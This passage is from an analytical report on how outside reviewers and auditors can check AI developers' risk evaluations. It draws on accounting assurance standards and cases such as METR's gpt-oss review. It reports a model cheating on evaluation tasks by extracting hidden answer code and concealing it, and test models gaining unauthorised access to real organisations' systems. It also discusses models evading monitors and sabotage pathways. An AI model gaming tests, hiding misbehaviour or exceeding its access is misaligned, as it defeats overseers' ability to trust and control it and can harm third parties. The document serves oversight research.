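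The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of evaluation runs. The transcripts and the draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model on which the company had tried the method. METR mentions no gpt-oss transcripts among these materials, and OpenAI took the reviewers' recommendations into account when it ran the gpt-oss experiments. The reviewers were therefore commenting on a procedure, and their evidence of how it worked came from a trial on another model. They could also question the researchers in a session that lasted one hour, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

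OpenAI set limits on what the reviewers could recommend. A suggestion was in scope if it would improve elicitation or add evaluations, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data that OpenAI could obtain. METR calls this scope "intentionally narrow" and lists several things it did not judge:

- the model's capabilities as a whole
- whether OpenAI should release the weights
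- whether OpenAI's reasons for its risk thresholds were valid (OpenAI had asked only whether the reasons were clear and whether it had elicited the evidence properly)
- the danger from attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, including a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes its own weights, which others develop further

Within these limits, METR made 17 recommendations. Seven were about elicitation, six were about further evaluations, one was for a safeguard, and three were requests for information. METR marked six as urgent and later compared them with the published paper. Several refer to ProtocolQA, a test in which the model has to find and correct a mistake in a laboratory protocol.

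| Urgent recommendation | What METR found afterwards |
|---|---|
| Check the robustness of the ProtocolQA results | OpenAI fixed a version of the test that had overestimated performance, and reran all the models |
| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | OpenAI added protocols into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Show how scores change with more computing at test time | The paper has a plot for one evaluation |
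| State what computing, expertise and data a low-resource attacker would have | The paper defines its threat model |
| Separate refusals from inability, before and after fine-tuning | The paper reports results for a version trained only not to refuse |
| Give clear criteria for the High level, and reasons for including ProtocolQA | OpenAI explained the use of ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |

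METR counts the first five as implemented and the request for criteria as partly addressed. It reports that OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's breakdown by category adds up to 8. The model card counts recommendations from all the reviewers, not just METR's, and says OpenAI acted on 11 of 22, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labelled urgent.

The missing criteria matter more than the count. Of four biology evaluations, o3, which OpenAI considered close to High, had beaten the expert baseline on all but ProtocolQA. Whether a model reached High might therefore depend largely on this test of 108 questions. The fine-tuned gpt-oss also fell short of the experts on it, but METR could not find out how much higher it would have had to score. OpenAI first replied that it decides holistically. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds"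 for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. In the biology example, METR could have criticised the 200 questions and the elicitation, but it would not have known that the pass mark was 50%.

The reviewers did question the tests' validity. One of their urgent recommendations was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it imperfectly covers the troubleshooting that matters in the real world. OpenAI refused, saying that no other test gave the same safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. That is a good reason to keep the test, but it does not make the test a better measure of the risk. OpenAI also added a new evaluation, TroubleshootingBench, which uses 52 protocols that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work and that are not available online. A model is therefore less likely to have seen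 the answers, and the test is somewhat closer to practical work.

The review clearly improved the design. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI carried out the changes, because METR checked OpenAI's response mainly by reading OpenAI's paper and explanations. METR did not check whether the evaluations worked in practice, and OpenAI had not asked it to. Wallace and colleagues state that their paper does not aim to make a final determination of the risk from releasing gpt-oss.

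### Faults that documents may not reveal

The Frontier Model Forum concedes that methodology reviews miss errors that emerge only during testing, and it also acknowledges limits to holistic reviews. The documents under review describe what the developer intended, so they give limited insight into how the system performs under stress. The review's conclusion applies to one moment and may miss a later decline. An assessor who does no hands-on testing will be worse than a dedicated attacker at finding new ways round the safeguards, and two assessors with different expertise may judge the same argument differently. These admissions are more credible because the Forum's members include the companies that commission such reviews.

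METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 illustrates a problem of this kind. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Its standard rule is to count an attempt as a failure if the model cheated. According to METR, the detected cheating rate was higher than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

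| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. For GPT-5.4, counting successes that came from cheating had roughly doubled the estimate. Discarding the cheating attempts doesn't solve the problem either, because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

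A reviewer who read METR's test plan beforehand would have found a sensible rule about cheating. They might have asked how much the result depended on that rule, but they could not have known until the model had attempted the tasks. They also could not have learned from the written rule how much cheating the evaluators would notice, and any cheating the evaluators miss counts as success. METR published all three estimates. An evaluator who published only the 11.3-hour estimate would have followed the plan exactly and left readers far too confident in it.

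Anthropic found a different kind of fault in its cybersecurity evaluations. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), it disclosed that its models had reached the open internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The instructions stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, knew about the misconfiguration.

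A reviewer who studied the documents would have read the same instructions as the model and formed the same false belief, because the error was in how someone had set up the machines. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped to expose the problem sooner. A review of Anthropic's own systems might also have missed it, because a supplier provided the test environment. When a supplier is involved in a SOC 2 examination, management chooses between the inclusive method, which covers the supplier's services, and the carve-out method, which excludes the supplier's controls. A report on AI evaluations would need to state which method the reviewer had used.

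### Replication and sampling

To find faults like these, a reviewer has to examine what happened as well as what the developer planned. One way is to replicate the evaluation, which can expose mistakes in the original runs and, according to the Forum, show that the score depends on settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The two scores will differ somewhat, since a model rarely gives identical answers twice. If the model scored 46% on the biology test the first time and 48% the second, neither run would necessarily be wrong, so the reviewer should decide in advance how large a gap would count as a failure to replicate.

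The replicator also has to know exactly which model to use. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, and they warn that their figures are not exactly comparable with those in the model card, which reports on the released version. The Forum adds that replication takes a lot of time and computing, and that a developer may be unable to share the necessary techniques or infrastructure safely. Even a result that can be reproduced may not be valid, because repeating a test of textbook knowledge only measures textbook knowledge again.

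Reading a sample of the original runs takes less work. Auditors do much the same for Type 2 reports. They carry out fieldwork on a sample of days across the period, according to KirkpatrickPrice's *What is a SOC 2 Audit?* For an AI evaluation, the reviewer might check each sampled run's model version, settings, transcript and mark against the plan.

The number of runs a reviewer needs to check depends on how often runs deviate from the plan in some way that matters. If 5% of runs do, each randomly chosen run has a 0.95 chance of having no such deviation, and the chance that 25 runs all have none is 0.95²⁵, or about 0.28. A sample of 25 then has about a 72% chance of containing at least one deviation. To raise that chance to 95%, the reviewer needs 59 runs, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If only 1% of runs deviate, the reviewer needs 299.

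A deviation rate of 5% could change the result of the biology test, because it would affect ten of the 200 answers and the model's score is only eight answers from the threshold. Yet a reviewer who reads 25 runs will miss the problem more than a quarter of the time. If a reviewer reads 25 runs from a large set and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 11% of the runs deviate.

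These figures assume that the reviewer chooses runs at random and recognises any deviation in them. Both assumptions can fail. If mistakes are concentrated in one week, 59 runs from a few neighbouring days provide much less information than 59 spread over six months. The developer's own checks may also have covered an unrepresentative part of the data. For some of the gpt-oss biology tests, OpenAI used a classifier to flag runs in which the model might have cheated while browsing, and staff read all the flagged runs. To estimate how much cheating the classifier missed, a reviewer would need to sample the unflagged runs.

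Sampling is also a poor way to find very rare events. Anthropic examined 141,006 evaluation runs and found six that were part of the three incidents. A random sample of 25 runs would have had about a 0.1% chance of including any of the six, and a reviewer would have had to read roughly 55,000 for a 95% chance. Even Anthropic's much larger search missed a fourth incident at first. It took place in January, but the company discovered it in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

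Looking for the cause is a much more efficient way to find a fault of this kind. A reviewer who tried to open an outside website from one of the affected test machines would have learned within a minute that the connection was open. It is also more efficient to directly check other conditions the plan assumes, such as which files a model can read or whether it can see the answer key.

### Planted faults

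A reviewer can also insert faults deliberately and see whether the developer's process catches them. In the biology test, the reviewer might change a few entries in the marking key, or add some transcripts in which the model copies its answer from a leaked solution. The staff doing the checking should not know which items are false, and the reviewer has to remove the faults afterwards so that they don't affect the real score.

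Planting examples of bad behaviour helps a reviewer interpret a lack of findings. When a monitoring system reports nothing, the model may be behaving well or the system may be missing its bad behaviour. If the system also misses the planted examples, the reviewer knows that it is failing. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported bad behaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to conceal it. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this, because they might have learned to evade detection.

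If a reviewer plants 20 faults and the developer's staff find all of them, the staff may still miss other such faults. Staff with a true detection rate of 86% would find all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the one-sided 95% lower bound on the detection rate is about 86%. If they missed one of the 20, the bound would drop to about 78%. To support a claim, at the same confidence level, that staff catch at least 95% of such faults, the reviewer would have to plant 59 and see them catch every one.

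The calculation assumes that every fault has the same chance of being detected, independently of the others, and it applies only to faults of the kind planted. Staff who spot 20 altered marking keys may not notice that someone tested the wrong version of the model. This limitation is most serious for deception. A reviewer can plant transcripts in which a model lies clumsily, but a model that had learned to evade the monitor would, almost by definition, lie in ways the reviewer had not thought of. A high detection rate on planted lies is still useful, because a monitor that misses clumsy lies is unlikely to catch other lies.

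### Comparing predictions with events

Replication, sampling and planted faults mainly test whether the process runs as it should. To judge validity, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the process, such as later events. If a developer predicted that a model would not help untrained people much, the reviewer can return after a year and look for evidence that it did. OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss could be checked this way because anyone can now fine-tune the weights. A reviewer could test whether the most capable public versions exceed OpenAI's worst case.

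METR (2026) used later events in this way in its March review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This is evidence, but a rare incident may not occur within a few weeks, and one that does occur may go unnoticed. The fourth of Anthropic's evaluation incidents involved an early version of the same model, which had accessed outside systems in January, two months before METR's review. The incident occurred in testing and resulted from a misconfiguration, so it does not contradict what METR wrote about public use, but it does show that seven months can pass before a company learns what its model has done. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations in the July disclosure, and neither had noticed anything.

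Later events must also be able to prove the prediction wrong. A developer that writes "the risk is low" has predicted almost nothing, since a year without harm is compatible with both a low risk and a fairly high one. More specific predictions make a better test. For example, a developer might estimate how well untrained volunteers would do at a harmless laboratory task with the model's help, and then run the trial. If the volunteers did much better than the developer had inferred from the score of 46%, the reviewer would have direct evidence against that inference.

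### The case for reviewing the design alone

Despite these limits, the best argument for a design review is that a reviewer who reads the plan before the main runs can still change the tests. OpenAI made several substantive changes to the gpt-oss tests after hearing from its reviewers. It added training data on debugging protocols, replaced an outdated virology test with the latest version, and tried stronger software for supporting the model in cybersecurity tasks. If the same reviewers had instead replicated the original tests perfectly after release, they could only have confirmed the results of those weaker tests.

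It also makes sense to review the design first, because there is no point in sampling transcripts to see whether staff marked the 200 questions correctly if the questions measure the wrong thing. A similar order is common in SOC 2. KPMG's *SOC2* (2025) suggests that a company consider a Type 1 report for its first examination and then move on to Type 2. A Type 2 auditor has to wait for the review period to end, and KPMG notes that the report typically comes out 30 to 45 days later. A developer that has to decide on a release next month cannot wait for half a year of evidence.

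A design review also requires fewer resources. The gpt-oss reviewers needed only documents, transcripts and conversations with the researchers, not the infrastructure to repeat the fine-tuning, so more organisations can do this kind of review and a developer can more easily get several opinions.

The argument from timing holds only if the review is early. OpenAI required recommendations to be feasible within 14 business days, which excluded improvements such as building a large new evaluation or running a trial with volunteers. An early review is most valuable for improvements like these. A developer that wants them has to invite reviewers months before release, when it may not yet know exactly what the model will be able to do.

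A design review is a sensible choice for a new evaluation that has no runs to inspect yet, or for a developer that mainly wants advice. Stopping at a design review is harder to justify once the developer cites a score as a reason to release a model. By then the runs exist, and reading 59 of them takes far less work than repeating the evaluation.

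## What levels of assurance can a reviewer give?

A reviewer who has read 59 runs of the biology test and found no deviations has to decide how to word the result. They could list the checks and their outcomes and leave readers to judge, report that they found nothing wrong, or go further and state that the developer ran the test properly. Accountants have a standard form for each option, and their rules set how much work a reviewer must do before using it.

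The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the main international rules for assurance. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) applies to assurance on almost anything other than past financial figures. It covers, for example, assurance on a sustainability report or a company's compliance with a law, and it would also cover assurance on an AI developer's statement about its own testing.

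### Agreed-upon procedures

The most limited form of review has a separate standard, the IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020). The reviewer and the client agree on a list of checks, and the reviewer performs them and reports the findings without giving an opinion. In the standard's model engagement letter, an accountant lists every contract worth over $25,000 and checks the bidding records to see whether at least three approved contractors bid on each one. Another accountant doing the same checks should get equivalent results.

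For the biology test, such a report might read: "We added up the marks for the 200 answers and got a total of 92. We compared the model version in each run log with the version in the test plan. Four logs listed an earlier version." Readers would have to decide for themselves whether four runs on the wrong version matter.

They would also have to judge whether these were the right checks. The report has to state that the reviewer takes no position on that, and that further checks might have found other problems. The reviewer must still refuse the work if the checks look unsuitable, for example because someone picked them to bias the readers. The international code of ethics does not require the reviewer to be independent of the client for this kind of work, although a contract or national rules may.

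American rules originally assumed that only the parties who had agreed on the checks would read the results. *AT Section 201*, from the PCAOB, which oversees audits of US public companies, restricts the report to those parties because they take responsibility for whether the checks are sufficient. The AICPA now permits reports for general use, according to Thomson Reuters' *AICPA Issues Standards for Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements*. A developer could therefore publish a report for readers who had no say in the checks.

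### Limited and reasonable assurance

In an assurance engagement, the reviewer chooses the checks and draws a conclusion about the developer's claim. The two levels differ in how much risk the reviewer accepts of giving a clean conclusion on a claim that is materially wrong. An error is material if it could affect readers' decisions. Because the model's score is so close to the threshold, ten marking errors might be material, though two probably aren't.

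For *limited assurance*, the reviewer reduces this risk to an acceptable level, though one higher than for reasonable assurance. They may rely mostly on questioning staff and making comparisons that would reveal anything unusual, with smaller samples and little or no testing of controls. For the biology test, the reviewer might interview the head of testing, compare the score with those of earlier models and read 15 transcripts. The conclusion is worded negatively: "From the work described above, we know of no reason to think that the developer departed materially from its test plan."

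However, the reviewer must follow up on any warning sign. If one of the 15 transcripts shows a refusal marked as a wrong answer, ISAE 3000 requires the reviewer to do more work until they can decide whether the problem is material.

Limited assurance ranges from a little more than trivial to just below reasonable, so a reader can't tell from the phrase alone how much the reviewer did. The standard therefore requires a summary of the work, usually more detailed than the one for reasonable assurance, and a statement that limited assurance is substantially lower.

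For *reasonable assurance*, the reviewer must reduce the risk to an acceptably low level. They must understand the developer's controls over the claim, assess their design, and confirm that they exist by doing more than asking staff. If they plan to rely on the controls, they must also test whether the controls operated effectively. In the biology example, this could mean choosing runs at random, re-marking the answers, checking model versions against server records, and confirming that a third marker settled the disagreements. The reviewer states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the developer ran the biology test in accordance with its plan of 1 March, in all material respects." Some risk remains because the reviewer tests samples, controls can fail, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

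| Form | American name | Who chooses the checks | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | Agreed-upon procedures | Reviewer and client together | A list of findings |
| Limited assurance | Review | Reviewer | "We found no reason to think the claim is wrong" |
| Reasonable assurance | Examination | Reviewer | "In our opinion, the claim is right" |

The AICPA based its American rules for examinations and reviews on the international standard ISAE 3000, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued*. "Review" therefore has a technical meaning for accountants. ISRS 4400 lists it, along with "certify" and "verify", among the words that could mislead readers of an agreed-upon procedures report. AI evaluators mostly use "review" in its everyday sense, so a published review of a developer's testing may not correspond to any of the three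 forms.

METR and the other outside reviewers who commented on gpt-oss made recommendations to help OpenAI improve its tests. This would probably count as consulting under ISAE 3000, which can be very useful to the client but doesn't come with a level of assurance.

An accounting firm that examined the biology test would also need help from a biologist. ISAE 3000 allows this if the firm checks the biologist's competence and objectivity and keeps full responsibility for the conclusion. The IAASB (2026) recently made narrow amendments to its standards on the use of outside experts.

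### Qualified, adverse and withheld conclusions

All the sample conclusions so far are clean. When the reviewer finds a material error or cannot get enough evidence, the form of the conclusion depends on how widespread the problem is. Suppose the developer claims that it ran all ten of its biology evaluations as planned.

| | The problem is material but confined | The problem is pervasive |
|---|---|---|
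| The claim is wrong | *Qualified:* the claim holds except for one evaluation, in which a single biologist did all the marking | *Adverse:* the claim is false, because staff ran most of the evaluations on an earlier model |
| The evidence is missing | *Qualified:* the claim holds except that the logs of one evaluation were unavailable | *Disclaimer:* the reviewer gives no conclusion, because the developer kept no logs |

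A reviewer who issues a disclaimer offers no support for the developer's claim, but also hasn't found that the developer did anything wrong in its testing. Readers can easily mistake a disclaimer for mild criticism. Where the law allows, the reviewer can also withdraw from the work.

Under ISAE 3000, a reviewer who set out to give reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance on the grounds that there was too little evidence. If the client's restrictions would clearly lead the reviewer to disclaim a conclusion, the reviewer should not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. These rules would affect AI reviews because developers often restrict access. For example, OpenAI declined to show METR its internal thresholds for the High level in biology. If METR had been asked for assurance that gpt-oss fell below High, it would have had to qualify its conclusion,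 give no conclusion, or refuse the work.

### The audit risk model

How much checking is enough for reasonable assurance? Financial auditors approach this question through audit risk, the risk of giving the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a material error. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 8*, since renumbered AS 1101, treats it as a function of two things: the risk that the accounts contain such an error, and the risk that the auditor fails to detect it. The usual teaching version, which Fieldguide's *Audit Risk* sets out, splits the first of these in two and multiplies:

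audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance of a material error before anyone checks for one. Control risk is the chance that the developer's own checks fail to catch the error. Detection risk is the chance that the reviewer also misses it.

Suppose the biology test is new and complicated, so its inherent risk is 0.8. The developer's checks catch half of all material errors, which makes control risk 0.5. Before the review, the chance that the result contains a material error is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the reviewer wants an audit risk of at most 0.05, detection risk can be no higher than 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125. This means the reviewer's procedures must catch at least seven in eight of the remaining errors.

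The allowed detection risk determines how many runs the reviewer has to read. If a material error would show up in 5% of runs, the reviewer has to read 41 randomly chosen runs to bring the chance of missing it below 0.125. A reviewer who hasn't tested the developer's checks can't rely on them and has to set control risk at 1. Detection risk can then be no more than 0.0625, which raises the sample to 55 runs. If the reviewer wanted only limited assurance and accepted an audit risk of, say, 0.2, 14 runs would be enough with control risk at 0.5.

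An audit risk of 0.05 does not mean that a clean report has a 5% chance of being wrong. Out of 100 such engagements, 60 would involve no material error. The reviewer would find the error in 35 of the others and miss it in 5. That leaves 65 clean reports, of which 5 are wrong, or about 7.7%. (This assumes that the reviewer never raises a false alarm.)

These figures only illustrate the reasoning. ISAE 3000 describes assessing these risks as a matter of judgment, not precise measurement, even for ordinary engagements. Assessing them is harder for AI evaluations because nobody has a long record of how often the results turn out to be materially wrong, so 0.8 is little better than a guess.

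The sampling calculation also leaves out errors that more reading would not reveal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 200 questions measure textbook knowledge instead of practical help. The developer's staff believe the questions measure practical help, and the reviewer only checks that the staff marked the answers correctly. The chance of a wrong conclusion is then at least 0.10, twice the target, even if the reviewer reads all 200 answers. Fieldguide notes that testing every item in a set of accounts removes the risk of an unlucky sample, but not the risk of having tested for the wrong thing. Something similar happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, where the company and its supplier both wrongly believed that the test machines were offline.

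The model is still useful for planning. It shows that a developer with good controls needs less outside checking, but only if the reviewer has evidence that the controls work.

### AI Assurance Levels

Each of the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier developers includes the access of the levels below it.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
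|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
| Access to systems | Black-box use of several model versions, with the reasoning text and the option to switch off safety filters | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed logs | Model weights and live configurations, with logs that reveal tampering |
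| Access to the company | Organisation chart, written representations, some key staff | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, interviews across several teams | Any system, process or decision, and internal messages about safety | Full access for several independently chosen teams, and short-notice inspections |
| Methods | The auditor's own capability tests, limited red teaming, reading of documents | Reproducing a sample of the developer's evaluations, extensive red teaming, checks for sandbagging, matching the tested model to the released one | Continuous automated monitoring, study of the models' internal workings, following major decisions as they happen | Verification of hardware, destructive tests on sample chips, rewards for whistleblowers, attacks on the verification methods themselves |
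| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Achievable now | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

With black-box access, an auditor can send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings, and grey-box access lies in between. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

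An audit at AAL-1 can find dangerous capabilities that appear under standard testing, basic failures in safeguards, and obvious gaps between a developer's policies and its documents. The auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust and would miss a capability that takes skill to elicit, an undisclosed system, or anything staff deliberately hid. In the sample conclusion, an auditor with three weeks of access found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. In the biology test, an AAL-1 auditor could try their own questions on the model but probably wouldn't learn that one of the developer's markers had stopped marking.

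They would have a much better chance at AAL-2, where the auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence. An audit at this level can reveal carelessness, selective reporting of favourable results, and differences between policy and practice in the areas examined. In the sample conclusion, the auditor has reproduced the developer's capability evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. AAL-2 is the most relevant of the four levels for reviewing an evaluation process, but it still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor.

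Much of AAL-3 is meant to remove those assumptions. By default, the audit covers everything the company does, and someone other than the company has to pay the auditors. The auditors could detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. The sample conclusion is that records of computing use show no hidden runs above an agreed size. An auditor could still miss a conspiracy between several parties, or sabotage of the monitoring equipment.

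AAL-4's standard of proof comes from arms control. Brundage and colleagues think this level might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Auditors at this level should be able to catch even fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards. The sample conclusion is that hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company complied with limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even if it tried to evade them. Entirely new evasion methods or an attack on an unknown flaw in the cryptography could still succeed.

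Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain and say the dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments starting soon. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They want at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI and would like the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon.

The period they gave for AAL-2 has now passed. Transluce, one of the embedded assessors at OpenAI, has access to transcripts that resembles the access at AAL-2, but its six-week pilot is too short for that level and too narrow, since AAL-2 also covers the company's practices more broadly. AAL-3 looks further away, because if Von Arx is right that none of the four embedded assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, none has the access it requires.

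### Two meanings of "limited assurance"

Brundage and colleagues use "limited assurance" in a sense that overlaps with the accounting one. The sample conclusion for AAL-1 has the negative form that accountants use, and both schemes expect the reviewer to do less work at this level than at higher ones.

An accounting level applies to a single conclusion and depends on the risk that it is wrong, whereas an AAL applies to a whole audit and combines how much the auditor could see, how much of the company they covered, and how well their methods would withstand deception.

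Suppose a reviewer spends three weeks on the biology test alone, with access to all 200 answers, the run logs and the server records. That could well be enough for reasonable assurance about how staff ran the test. The same work would be hard to place on the AAL scale, because its length and narrow scope suggest AAL-1 but the access to logs is typical of AAL-2.

The schemes also treat fraud differently. A financial auditor who gives reasonable assurance has to consider material misstatements "due to error or fraud", as the PCAOB puts it. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 are less likely to detect fraud than honest mistakes. A "moderate" audit could therefore take months, cost over $1 million and still not give what an accountant calls reasonable assurance.

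This difference partly reflects the available evidence. An accountant who doubts a cash balance can check it with the bank, but a reviewer who doubts the log of an evaluation run can usually compare it only with the developer's other records. Rerunning the evaluation is the closest a reviewer can get to independent confirmation, though the developer still supplies the model.

Combining several qualities in one label is useful because AI audits have no standard scope. Financial statements have a standard form, so readers of an audit opinion already know roughly what it covers. A label that includes breadth gives readers of an AI audit some of that information. But AI audits are often uneven. A team might get white-box access to one model for two weeks and learn nothing about how the company makes decisions. Rating that audit AAL-1 would understate its technical work, while AAL-3 would greatly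 overstate the assurance it gives overall. Until audits become more uniform, reporting access, breadth and resistance to deception separately would be more informative than a single number.

### Being very sure about very little

A reviewer can be almost certain that 92 marks add up to 92, which would be reasonable assurance, or close to it, about something that hardly matters on its own. Another reviewer might spend months on a developer's entire safety programme and offer only limited assurance. The second conclusion is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the company, even though its level of assurance is lower.

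It therefore makes little sense to ask what level of assurance a review gave as a whole. ISAE 3000 lets a reviewer draw separate conclusions about separate parts of a claim and give each its own level. A report on the biology test could do this as follows.

| Claim | Level within reach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered 92 of the 200 questions correctly under the marking key | Reasonable | The reviewer can mark all the answers again |
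| Staff ran the test according to its plan | Reasonable | The reviewer can compare a sample of run records with the plan |
| The developer disclosed every abandoned run | Limited | The reviewer can search the logs and question staff, but a deleted run may leave little trace |
| A model that scores 46% would not give an untrained person much help | None at present | There is no agreed way to judge this |

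A single assurance label for the whole table would be misleading. "Reasonable" would overstate what the reviewer knows about the last two claims, and "none" would ignore solid evidence about the first two.

ISAE 3000 also has a safeguard against choosing only flattering claims. Before accepting work on one part of a larger subject, the reviewer should consider whether assurance on that part will meet readers' needs. The standard gives the example of a company that wants assurance on its successful environmental programmes but doesn't report on more significant ones with worse results. A developer would be doing the same if it asked for assurance on the 46% score but left out a second biology test on which the model did much worse.

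### Is reasonable assurance possible without agreed criteria?

Many people would object to the word "reasonable" in that table. Financial auditors can give positive opinions because they have detailed accounting rules and long experience of how accounts go wrong, and AI evaluation has neither. Developers disagree about thresholds, tests go out of date within months, and some models show signs of detecting that they are being tested. On this view, any positive opinion about an evaluation process implies the reliability of a financial audit without the rules and experience that support one.

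ISAE 3000 supports a large part of the objection. Under the standard, suitable criteria must be relevant to readers' decisions, complete, neutral and understandable. They must also be reliable, so that different reviewers who apply them in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. A vague expectation such as "The model must not provide substantial help to a novice" would not qualify, because one specialist may regard a 10% improvement in the novice's chances as substantial and another may not.

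The objection also applies to limited assurance, which its supporters may not intend. Under ISAE 3000, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so a reviewer who lacks good criteria, rather than evidence, can't solve the problem by making a weaker statement. If nobody can say what would count as substantial help, then "we found no reason to think that the model gives substantial help" has no clear meaning.

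The criteria also have to be available to the people who will rely on the report, so confidential thresholds limit whom a reviewer can report to. A reviewer who had seen OpenAI's internal thresholds for gpt-oss could have reported on them to OpenAI's board, if the board had seen them too. A public report would have been much harder to justify, because its readers could not have known what the model was measured against.

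But the objection doesn't apply equally to every claim. To check the claim that "staff ran the biology test according to its plan", a reviewer uses the plan as the criterion. It sets out the model version, the number of attempts, the marking key and how to handle disagreements. Two competent reviewers with the same records should usually agree on whether staff followed it. They don't need a mature science of evaluation, any more than an auditor needs a theory of good management to check whether two directors signed a contract.

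The plan still has to meet the other requirements. It may not be neutral, because the developer wrote it, and it may be incomplete, for example if it doesn't mention refusals. ISAE 3000 rules out specially written criteria if they would produce a misleading report. A reviewer might therefore have to insist that the developer fix the plan or disclose the gap before giving any assurance that staff followed it.

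Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusions for their levels fit this reply well. Only the AAL-1 conclusion is about what a model can do, and it is in the negative form. The conclusions for the three higher levels are about checkable facts: whether the developer's results could be reproduced, and whether it followed a procedure, hid any training runs, or kept to agreed limits. An auditor at AAL-4 might be nearly certain that a developer had concealed nothing and still not know whether the biology questions measure the right skills.

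A reviewer could give some opinions that fall between confirming checkable facts and predicting danger. One sample opinion in ISAE 3000 concerns a financial forecast. The reviewer states that the company prepared the forecast properly according to stated criteria, but does not promise that the company will earn the predicted profit. A reviewer could similarly give an opinion on whether a developer derived its risk assessment from the test results by an accepted method. However, there is no accepted method. STREAM covers how developers report their biology tests, but it doesn't include a method for estimating risk from a score.

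The objection therefore applies to the claim that matters most to readers, that the model would not help an untrained person much, but not to the records on which that claim depends. Assurance about the records is still useful, because the claim is worthless if staff tested the wrong model or miscounted the answers. A developer would be mistaken to postpone checking the records until the science has matured.

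## What have reviewers concluded about developers' own risk reports?

No accepted method converts test scores into a level of risk, so a reviewer who calls a model's risk low is giving an expert opinion. METR has given several such opinions on Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues how much danger its models pose. METR had commented only on OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss, but it also judged Anthropic's conclusions and agreed each time that the risk was low or very low. It has been less impressed by the evidence, which it called inadequate in one case.

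### The pilot sabotage report

Anthropic published its first report of this kind in October 2025, as practice for duties it might later have under its safety framework. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 would autonomously take misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not fully negligible".

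They examined nine pathways to such a catastrophe. A model might, for example, poison the training data of its successors, do deliberately poor work on safety research, or sabotage decisions inside a government. They also made three general claims about Opus 4 that count against all nine.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rates the claims on three scales:

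- *Adequacy of information:* did Anthropic present its evidence clearly, without gaps that it could easily have filled?
- *Analytical rigour:* does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic as confident as the evidence allows?
- *Agreement:* does METR think the claim has strong support, whether from Anthropic's report or from other sources?

On the first two scales, METR rated a claim "sufficient", "non-critical" (at least one significant issue) or "critical". It also graded each issue as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the key conclusion. A critical issue would probably overturn that conclusion.

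| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 | Information | Rigour | METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
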